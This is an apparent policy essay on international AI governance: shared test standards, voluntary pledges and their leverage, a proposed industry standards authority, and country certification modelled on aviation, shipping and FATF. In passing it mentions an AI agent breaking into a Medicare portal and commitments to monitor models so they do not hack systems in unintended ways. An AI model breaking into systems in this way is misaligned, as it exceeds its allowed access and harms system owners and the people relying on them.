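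One part of this objection applies to any shared standard, even a voluntary one. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said his country would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. If every country uses the same test and it misses half the dangerous models, that half gets through everywhere. If three countries use different tests that each miss half, and their errors are unrelated, only one dangerous model in eight passes all three. Real tests miss some of the same models, so the gain would be smaller, and developers would have to pay for three evaluations. Still, this is a good reason for a forum to set a common minimum and let its members add their own tests.

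The usual remedy is regular review, but the history of the Data Encryption Standard suggests that this is too weak. The American government adopted this method of scrambling data in 1977 and was supposed to review it every five years. It reaffirmed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993, though the key was short and computers kept getting faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine that found a key in 56 hours. The government did not withdraw the standard until 2005. With an expiry date, a test would lapse unless those who wanted to keep it could show that it still worked. Even a standard that expired after one year would cover six generations of models at the pace Sacks described.

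An expiry date cannot supply a good test where none exists. The objection is therefore strong against requiring models to pass today's ability tests before release, but much weaker against duties that do not depend on such tests. For example, a regulator can check whether a developer disconnected a model from the internet during a cyberattack evaluation, or told a victim within three days, without knowing how to measure the model's intentions.

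### Countries that build no frontier models

Most countries have no frontier developer, so their governments have reason to fear that a body able to limit the spread of models would do so at their expense. Kratsios appealed to this fear in New Delhi, saying that a preoccupation with safety "isolates developing countries" and recalling that an American export framework, since repealed, had put partners such as India in a "second tier".

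India has faced this kind of arrangement before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states, and India has always refused to join it, calling it discriminatory. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and set export rules without the buyers' involvement. India had great difficulty importing reactors and fuel until the group made an exception for it in 2008.

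Foreign users of AI already depend on decisions in Washington. For 18 days in June 2026, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide because of the US government, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). In July, American officials were negotiating voluntary release standards that would also clarify who could have access to advanced models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). Countries without frontier developers have no formal say in such decisions, which gives them a reason to want a forum.

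Governments of developing countries have mostly asked for a place in AI governance. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), the closing text of a task force chaired by South Africa, supports arrangements that allow "the meaningful participation of developing countries". At the General Assembly in 2026, speakers brought up AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five in 2022, and the Center on International Cooperation lists equitable access among the main concerns. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call. This suggests that these governments object to a forum that would exclude them, rather than to shared standards.

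China supports the same cause. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reports that Jiang Chenghua, a vice minister of commerce, told the Chapel Hill meeting that the UN should be the main channel for standards, that the standards should not discriminate, and that open source was an effective way to narrow the digital divide. China has its own interests here, because its developers publish many open-weight models and would gain users if others relied on them, but that doesn't make the point about access wrong.

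A precedent from public health shows how countries with less technology can win better terms. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to laboratories working with the World Health Organization, because foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers that receive samples commit to giving something in return, such as a share of their vaccine in a pandemic. Countries without frontier AI developers could bargain with access to their customers instead. Kratsios said more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States.

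A forum could offer its poorer members seats on its committees, money for their own evaluators, and guaranteed access to certified models as hosted services. Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should be able to audit the systems it uses, and a common fund could pay for this. But no fund could give Kenya the same influence as the United States or China, whose consent matters more because the developers are there. A hosted service also can't fully replace a copy that a country can run independently, because the owner can switch the service off. If a forum kept the weights of a dangerous model from the public, poorer countries would lose that independence even if everyone agreed that the danger was real.

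### A power that others could misuse

In New Delhi, Kratsios warned that centralised management in the name of safety increases the danger of "tyrannical control". People on the other side share part of this fear. Yoshua Bengio, who wants international cooperation on AI, told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of three major threats, along with misuse and loss of control. Altman and Amodei also asked the world to keep the power of AI from ending up with one company or country.

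The objection assumes that governments will use a power for purposes other than its stated one. Some already combine safety and censorship in one set of rules. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment. If a forum's standard covered "harmful content", China could claim that this system complies. Others fear that China would shape the forum itself. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China's diplomacy on AI governance threatens the American lead in technology.

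The obvious defence is a narrow remit. Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A test of whether a model helps people make pathogens would be hard to use against a newspaper. Cybersecurity is more difficult, because getting round a company's firewall takes similar skills to getting round a government's censorship. If the forum banned models from helping with hacking too broadly, it would also stop them from helping dissidents avoid censorship.

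A narrow remit may not stop governments from misusing the forum's power. The constitution of Interpol, the international police organisation, forbids it to act in political cases, yet governments have used its wanted-person notices against their critics abroad. A notice that China obtained against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, stood for about two decades before Interpol deleted it in 2018. A slow correction would be even less use to an AI developer, because a company that won its appeal after six months would regain the right to sell a model that newer ones had already overtaken. It would be better if any order to stop a model lapsed after, say, 30 days unless an independent panel confirmed it and published its reasons.

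Governments can block models without a forum, as the June shutdown showed, so the danger depends on how much power a forum would add. If it only wrote standards, it would add little beyond a respectable pretext for blocking a model. If it could tell every member to refuse a model at once, a developer that one government disliked could lose most of its market, and future leaders of the main member states would inherit that power. Appeals and a narrow remit reduce this danger but cannot remove it. This is a reason to leave the decision to block a model with national authorities, which their own courts can overrule, even though some members will then enforce the standard less strictly than others.

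### Where the remedies conflict

Several of these safeguards conflict. Secret test questions make it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but critics who fear capture and abuse want the tests to be public. A forum could show the secret questions to an appeals panel and publish them after replacing them, but it would have to keep paying for new ones. Frequent expiry dates protect against outdated tests but raise the fixed costs that favour large companies. Giving more votes to countries without frontier developers would make the forum fairer but would probably make the American government less willing to join. A remit narrow enough to prevent censorship may leave out a danger that nobody foresaw.

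A duty to report incidents avoids most of these conflicts. It requires no test of a model's abilities, places little burden on a careful developer, and gives no government a new way to block a model. Even a government as protective of its sovereignty as the Trump administration has been able to make a deal on incidents. But reporting does not directly stop a dangerous model from spreading, and a forum that tries to do so has to accept some of the risks its critics describe.

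## What counts as leverage, and whether voluntary pledges have it

Most international texts on AI have so far had little force, though critics of a forum fear the force its standards would have. Politicians call these texts "binding" and opponents call them "toothless", often without saying which of four properties they mean. A rule is legally binding if a court would recognise a duty to follow it. It is enforceable if someone can impose a loss on those who break it. People comply with it when they do what it requires, whatever their reasons. It is effective if there is less of the harm it was meant to reduce than there would have been without it.

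History has examples of each property without, or almost without, the others. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, most of the world's states renounced war as an instrument of policy. The pact was legally binding but set no penalty for breaking it, and within eleven years Japan, Italy and Germany had invaded other countries.

Hollywood's Production Code had no legal force, but the studios could enforce it. From 1934 their trade association refused a seal of approval to films that broke the Code's rules on sex and crime. The biggest studios owned many of the best cinemas, which would not show a film without the seal. A 1948 Supreme Court ruling forced the studios to sell their cinemas, and in the 1950s some producers made money from films released without the seal.

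In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. No law required this, and nobody could punish a laboratory that went ahead. As far as anyone knows, scientists still held off until a conference the following year set conditions for resuming. Later work suggested that most of the experiments were much safer than feared, so the pause may have prevented very little harm even though compliance was nearly perfect.

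In 1998, European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, with no penalty for failure. They missed the target, but the official average still fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 154. The promise probably helped, though high fuel taxes and a shift to diesel engines also contributed. The European Union then passed a law that fined manufacturers for exceeding an emissions limit.

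Even a rule that is binding, enforceable and obeyed can fail. The *Titanic* carried more lifeboats than British law required, but they had room for only about half the people on board. The requirement rose with a ship's tonnage only up to 10,000 tons, and the *Titanic* was more than four times that size.

### When a developer complies

Leverage is a matter of enforceability, and it comes in degrees. Suppose that a developer cares only about money. It will follow a rule when

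*p* × *L* > *G*

where *G* is what it gains by ignoring the rule, *L* is what it loses if the breach has consequences, and *p* is the chance that somebody catches the breach and acts on it. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968.

Suppose a developer can gain $0.4 billion by skipping a month of required testing and reaching customers before its rival. If the chance of a penalty is 0.2, the penalty must exceed $2 billion (0.4 ÷ 0.2) before complying becomes the cheaper choice.

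| Threat | Loss ($ billion) | Chance | Expected loss ($ billion) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Ignore the rule |
| The fine and a lost government contract | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.42 | Comply |
| Lost sales | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | Comply |
| Lost sales, if the regulator carries out one such threat in ten | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | Ignore the rule |

The EU's AI Act caps fines over general-purpose models at 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover, which is about $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. A fine of that size still fails to deter, but it would work if the chance of a penalty rose above 0.27, so better inspection can substitute for a heavier penalty.

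The last row shows that a very large threat can be a weak deterrent. A regulator that takes a popular model off the market also hurts the hospitals and businesses that use it, and the developer knows this. If the developer thinks the regulator will usually back down, a $10 billion threat deters it less than a $1.5 billion fine that the regulator would certainly impose.

Delay weakens a threat too. If the developer discounts the future at 20 per cent a year and the courts take four years to confirm a penalty, the penalty counts for slightly less than half its face value, so it would have to exceed about $4.1 billion instead of $2 billion.

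Companies do not always behave like this. Some follow a rule because their staff believe in it, and some break one because a warning never reached the right person. The people who decide may also have different incentives from the company. A manager who earns a bonus for an early release, and leaves before the fine arrives, collects part of *G* but bears none of *L*. This is why some financial regulators can penalise executives personally.

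### Losses that do not need a new regulator

Only a public authority can impose a fine or a ban, but a shared standard with no penalties of its own can still make a developer more likely to lose money in other ways.

Reputation is the most familiar form of leverage. A developer that people distrust can lose customers, investors and researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Skilled researchers are scarce, so resignations hurt a developer. But outsiders rarely see what happens inside a laboratory, and when several leading developers have had similar incidents, a worried customer may not know of a safer developer.

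Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A voluntary standard can help a claimant by showing which precautions were available. Following common practice is not always a defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warning, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

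In the United States, a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers, which the Federal Trade Commission can punish. This gives even voluntary pledges some legal weight, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

Liability works badly for the worst harms. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a developer worth $100 billion would lose no more from a $5 trillion accident than from a $100 billion one. Claimants also have to prove who caused the harm, which would be difficult if a criminal had used a modified copy of a downloaded model.

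Insurers can act before anything goes wrong. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 as a laboratory that American fire insurers helped to fund, because they wanted to know which electrical products would start fires in the buildings they insured. An AI insurer could likewise charge more, or refuse cover, if a developer failed a standard. But to set a sensible price, it needs records of past losses, and for AI agents these go back only a year or two.

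Governments are also large customers. American federal agencies generally require cloud services to have a security authorisation called FedRAMP, and a company without one loses the sale. An agency can often add a condition to its contracts faster than a legislature can pass a law. But a developer that sells mainly to consumers loses little if it can't sell to the government.

These losses can be added together. In the table's second row, the fine alone is too small, but adding a lost contract worth $0.6 billion changes the answer. To judge a pledge, one can ask who loses what, when, and by whose decision. If nobody can say, a developer has little reason to expect any loss.

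### Four pledges put to the test

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

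Three companies had frameworks of this kind when the Seoul summit opened. By the end of 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, counted twelve. The summit probably had some effect, although new laws in Europe and California were also pushing companies to adopt them. By METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework ten months after the deadline, and none of them faced a formal penalty.

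Companies that did publish could still fall short of their pledges. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without the usual safety report, which it published some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The consequence for the company was some bad press. Each company also sets its own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so competition can weaken the promise.

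California has since written part of the Seoul commitments into law. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Breaking the commitment now carries a defined penalty, but it is small compared with the possible gain. In the hypothetical case above, it would take 400 violations, each certain to bring the maximum penalty, to cancel out the gain.

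The White House accord of September 2026 (formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities) fits the year's incidents more closely. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models during training and after release, and make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor independently assesses them, and a board committee receives the reports.

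Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly drafted the text after a conversation at a state dinner (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The head of one signatory therefore wrote the rule for all six, and the original text had no timetable. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

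On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the companies. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The "critical areas" that the controls should monitor are also not fully defined, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) points out. Each company writes the standards that its auditor will apply, and under these dates it can hire the auditor a month before it has settled them.

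In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The accord therefore meets the test on who has to act and when, but not on what they would lose if they didn't.

A signatory might still hesitate to break a promise it made to a president whose administration buys AI services, controls technology exports, and was behind the June shutdown of two leading American models. This is leverage, but the president uses it at his own discretion and can do so for reasons unrelated to safety. On the day he signed, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology's growth and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A developer that heard him would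 probably think punishment unlikely.

The accord is easier to defend as a first stage. According to its text, it may in time make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the voluntary framework in many ways a positive step (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). If the auditors do serious work, legislators will have tested procedures to copy, much as the EU could build on the carmakers' failed promise. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The two views are compatible, since a pledge can prepare the way for a law without replacing it. But as Rugaber and colleagues note, the companies were already taking some of these measures or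 had promised to, so good compliance in January would not prove that the accord had changed much.

The Dumfries House Principles, which several developers signed in December 2026, do worst on the test. King Charles III had invited companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British–American relations, drafted the text. The signatories, who include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control and to protect the environment. LaCasse says it is unclear how binding the principles are. The larger problem is that an inspector couldn't tell from such general phrases what would count as a breach. If no one can identify a breach, *p* is close to zero, so multiplying it by even a very large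 *L* gives almost nothing. The principles may influence what engineers and executives think they owe the public, but a forum couldn't use them to decide whether a model should be released.

In September 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, an international non-governmental organisation, presented a much more technical text in Shanghai, a standard called "Large Language Model Security Requirements for Supply Chain". The Chinese companies Ant, Baidu and Tencent worked on it with the American companies Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Hale, in *First international standard for LLMs to be developed by US-China tech coalition*. The standard covers a model's whole life cycle and deals with data leaks, tampering and suppliers that break the rules.

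The standard shows that companies from the two rival countries can agree on technical requirements while their governments are restricting trade in chips. Security was an easier subject to agree on because a company that buys data or software wants its suppliers to be secure whatever its rivals do, so nobody had to give up an advantage. Agreeing on when to delay a release would be much harder.

The academy cannot fine a company, but a buyer can write a standard into a contract. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies, for example, require shops to follow a private security standard for card data. If a shop ignores it, the card companies can charge the shop's bank, which can pass on the cost or stop the shop from taking cards. So the shop knows what it may lose and who will decide. Each bank or health ministry could likewise decide for itself whether to impose the supply-chain standard on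 its suppliers.

None of the four texts makes an authority outside the companies responsible for punishing a breach. In the Paris Declaration, as the Dutch government published it, the states at least defer to national authorities.

### A self-regulator without a duty to join

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Joining would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

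Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them.

FINRA's power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which requires most brokers that deal with the public to join a registered association. FINRA is the one they join, so a broker that loses its membership loses most of its business. FINRA fully meets the test for leverage because it can take away a broker's right to trade after a disciplinary hearing, subject to review by the SEC and then the courts.

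The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, registered with the SEC in 1939, but brokers had no general duty to join until Congress made membership compulsory for most of them in 1983. The law under which it registered let it forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. Outsiders had to buy at the public's price and could hardly make a living in some parts of the business. A voluntary body can therefore have leverage if its members control something that outsiders need. But a statute allowed the association's members to withhold the discounts. Without such permission, AI developers that jointly refused to deal with a rival would risk breaking competition law.

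The developers' plan has neither a legal duty nor a benefit of that kind. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, but that a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

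As of the latest reports, from late September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that it would also turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises into working standards. That could fix a weakness of the Seoul pledges, which each company interpreted for itself.

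The companies had not settled who could join, what powers of enforcement the authority would have, or whether it would test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department already does. Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations. The White House deadline for hiring auditors may pass before the authority has decided what makes an auditor qualified.

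Congress could create a legal duty for AI developers like the one FINRA relies on. Without one, federal agencies could still create leverage by buying only from members, and insurers could do so by offering members better terms. A stock exchange could also make safety checks a condition of listing. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has asked the SEC to consider standards under which companies would undergo an annual independent examination and report publicly on their AI safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Companies could avoid the condition by listing elsewhere, so it would have much more force if the big exchanges adopted it. The authority could also reserve benefits for its members, such as early warnings about attacks on their models, but withholding those warnings would undermine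 safety by leaving other developers easier to attack.

A law would bring government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without government review. An AI authority that wanted the power to keep a developer off the American market would face the same question, so the companies probably could not have FINRA's power without government oversight.

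Some of the criticism concerns who would benefit. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with them, but the risk of industry capture is real. FINRA addresses it with a board on which public members outnumber industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and proposes that the writing of safety requirements be funded entirely from outside the industry.

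Even a self-regulator with compulsory membership can miss serious wrongdoing. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which collapsed in 2008 with tens of billions of dollars missing from clients' accounts. Drawing on financial regulation more widely, Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight (Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*).

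The authority would have even less leverage abroad. An American law, like the EU's, would have little hold on foreign developers that did not sell in the market it covered. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan are likely to be reluctant to let a body funded by American industry judge international standards. They could still adopt its tests, check the results themselves and attach their own penalties.

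## Making market access depend on certification

Most governments can stop an American or Chinese developer from selling in their country, even though they cannot tell it how to run its laboratory. A country that does this alone loses access to useful models and may barely reduce the developer's income. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that many countries act together through an international body that certifies countries, rather than companies or models. Members would refuse products that rely on AI from countries without a certificate.

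### The scheme step by step

1. Governments set up an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator to enforce them.
3. The organisation audits the country, checking both the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, and grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Members forbid the import or sale of AI products whose supply chains run through an uncertified country. They can also stop exporting chips and other inputs to it.
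5. In the strictest version, a country keeps its own certificate only if it enforces these trade rules.

The law in the second step could require licences for large models, for the companies that train them, and for big data centres, which could not rent chips to unlicensed developers. Trager and colleagues suggested 10<sup>24</sup> training operations as a possible threshold, a tenth of the EU's figure, and expected regulators to adjust it. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a run of that size costs about $1.4 million, so the threshold would now cover many models far from the frontier.

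National regulators, rather than the organisation, would normally inspect laboratories, because foreign inspectors might carry trade secrets to a rival country. A small country without its own regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its companies.

A common weakness of international agreements is that punishing an offender also hurts the punisher, so each member waits for another to do it. Under the fifth step, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. But if a very large market left, the remaining members would have to stop buying its AI or lose their certificates, and Trager and colleagues concede that this could set off a cascade in which the rule collapses.

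### Where the pressure falls, and what it takes to start

A developer's market access would depend on its government's conduct as well as its own. If a country had no AI law, all its developers would lose their foreign sales, however careful they were, and all would have reason to lobby for a law. This is unfair to careful developers, but because the auditors would examine how a country supervises training and testing, the standard could cover models that never go on sale, like the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

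The pressure would also fall on companies outside the AI industry. A carmaker that designed its brakes with an uncertified model could be barred from exporting its cars. But inspectors couldn't tell from a finished brake which software helped design it, so members would probably have to begin with models and the services built directly on them.

Whether a government adopts the standard depends largely on how much of its trade the members control. Suppose a country's developers make $20 billion a year in profit abroad, and meeting the standard would cost the country $6 billion a year. If members account for 20 per cent of that foreign profit, staying out costs $4 billion, so the country stays out. If more countries join and the share rises to 35 per cent, staying out costs $7 billion, and joining becomes cheaper. Strict rules would cost more for a country with a large home market. If they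 cost it $15 billion a year and its foreign profit were the same, members would need to account for 75 per cent of that profit.

The scheme therefore puts the most pressure on countries that depend on exports and the least on the United States and China, which have the leading developers and large home markets. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. Developers might also doubt that members would block uncertified models, because doing so could mean losing the best American ones.

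Before it can start, the scheme needs agreed minimum standards, national regulators able to enforce them, and enough large markets taking part. Trager and colleagues proposed that a summit set milestones and that governments agree on the organisation's structure within six months, with a smaller group going first if necessary. They point out that 52 governments negotiated the founding treaty of international aviation in about a month at a conference in 1944. However, the United States called that conference and wanted a treaty, whereas it now opposes new institutions for AI.

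The founders would more likely be the EU and middle powers such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. At a panel in New Delhi, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe said that such countries could shape AI practice through pooled resources and "market leverage", according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Based on the figures above, they would have a fair chance of influencing one another's policies but a poor chance of influencing those of the United States.

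### Aircraft, ships and banks

Trager and colleagues modelled their scheme on three existing systems. One is in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits how each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. Only its member countries can ground aircraft. In May 2021 the American regulator decided that Mexico's supervision fell short of ICAO standards. Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican partners' flights under their own flight codes. Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023 and regained its rating that September.

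A country can depart from an ICAO standard, but Article 38 of the 1944 Chicago Convention obliges it to notify ICAO immediately of any difference, as ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* explains. Other countries must accept its pilots' licences and aircraft certificates if these meet ICAO's minimum standards, but can refuse them otherwise. A government can therefore make its own rules but may lose access abroad if it does. A similar arrangement might suit governments that worry about sovereignty over AI.

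But many countries do not declare their differences. More than 70 per cent had no effective system for identifying and reporting them, according to an ICAO document listed by GlobalSpec, a supplier of technical standards. An AI organisation would need auditors who looked for differences themselves.

Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts also made flying safer, so ICAO deserves only part of the credit.

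Shipping has a stronger defence against lenient governments. A ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and an owner can pick a country with lax supervision. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits these countries but cannot punish them. However, port officials may board a foreign ship, inspect it and detain it until the owner fixes any serious defects. European and Canadian authorities coordinate these inspections and rank flags by their record. They inspect a high-risk ship about every six months and may wait up to three years to inspect a low-risk one, so owners save money by choosing a flag with a good record.

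The main safety treaties also require port officials to treat ships from countries outside the treaty no more favourably than those from members, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in a country that never joined if it visits ports where officials inspect. Some tankers carrying sanctioned oil avoid such ports and sail under false flags. Similarly, a developer that sold only in countries outside the scheme would lose nothing by ignoring it.

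The closest model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries assess a country's laws and how well they work in practice. FATF puts a country with serious gaps on a public "grey list" if it agrees to fix them and on the "black list" if it does not cooperate. It asks other countries to take countermeasures against those on the black list.

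The grey list carries no formal restriction on transactions, but Kida and Paetzold (2021) found in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. They studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, using a statistical method that selects, from many other possible influences, the ones that best explain capital flows. Their data were quarterly, so a country that produces $100 billion a year would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter.

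The true effect may be much smaller. Several earlier studies found little or none, and the countries on the list have weak financial systems that might put off investors anyway. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank paper, puts the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or about $0.3 to $0.65 billion for the same country. It also finds a sudden drop when FATF published its decision, which suggests the listing itself matters. When countries came off the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss.

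Most of the penalty for being listed by FATF comes from banks, because dealing with a listed country means extra checks and more risk of trouble with their own regulators. Governments respond to the threat. In December 2022, South Africa amended five laws at once to try to avoid being listed. FATF listed it anyway two months later, then removed it in October 2025 after further reforms.

FATF therefore has leverage without a treaty. Whether it reduces crime is less clear, and Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not show that money laundering fell. The pressure is also uneven, since they found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership, but FATF never put the country on the grey list. An AI organisation would probably find it just as hard to refuse a certificate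 to its most powerful member.

### What carries over to software

Officials can stop an aircraft when it lands or a ship when it docks. A hosted model doesn't pass through such a checkpoint, but selling one usually involves local customers, payments, app stores and an office with a bank account, all of which a regulator can act on. Some individuals would still reach the service by disguising their location, but banks and hospitals, which are valuable customers, would mostly obey the law. Cloud companies could help enforce certification by refusing to resell uncertified models, much as banks help enforce FATF's standards, although the largest cloud companies are American and would be reluctant to offend Washington.

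Border controls work much less well for downloads. A member could forbid companies to use an uncertified open-weight model, but it could not keep the file out of the country.

Auditing a country works the same way for software as for banking. The process is slow. FATF's current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, and a developer that released a model every two months would release about 35 in that time. But a regulator's competence changes more slowly than a model does, so auditors can assess regulators less often than testers assess models.

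The EU already certifies countries in one networked field. Under its data-protection law, the European Commission can declare that a country protects personal data adequately, and companies may then send Europeans' data there without extra safeguards. The EU's highest court struck down such arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, but many companies kept sending data under special contracts. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for unlawful transfers, and less than two months later the Commission approved a new arrangement with Washington. A country's loss of certification can cost its companies a lot of money, but the EU has never been willing to cut off data flows to the United States, its most important partner, for long.

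### The AI Act as a working case

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for market access but lets developers release general-purpose models without certification or prior approval. These conditions took effect in August 2025. Every provider must document how its model works, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

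A code of practice explains how to meet these duties, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company that does not sign has to show that it complies in some other way. Signing a voluntary code has thus become the easiest way to satisfy a binding law, and a forum's standard could gain force in the same way.

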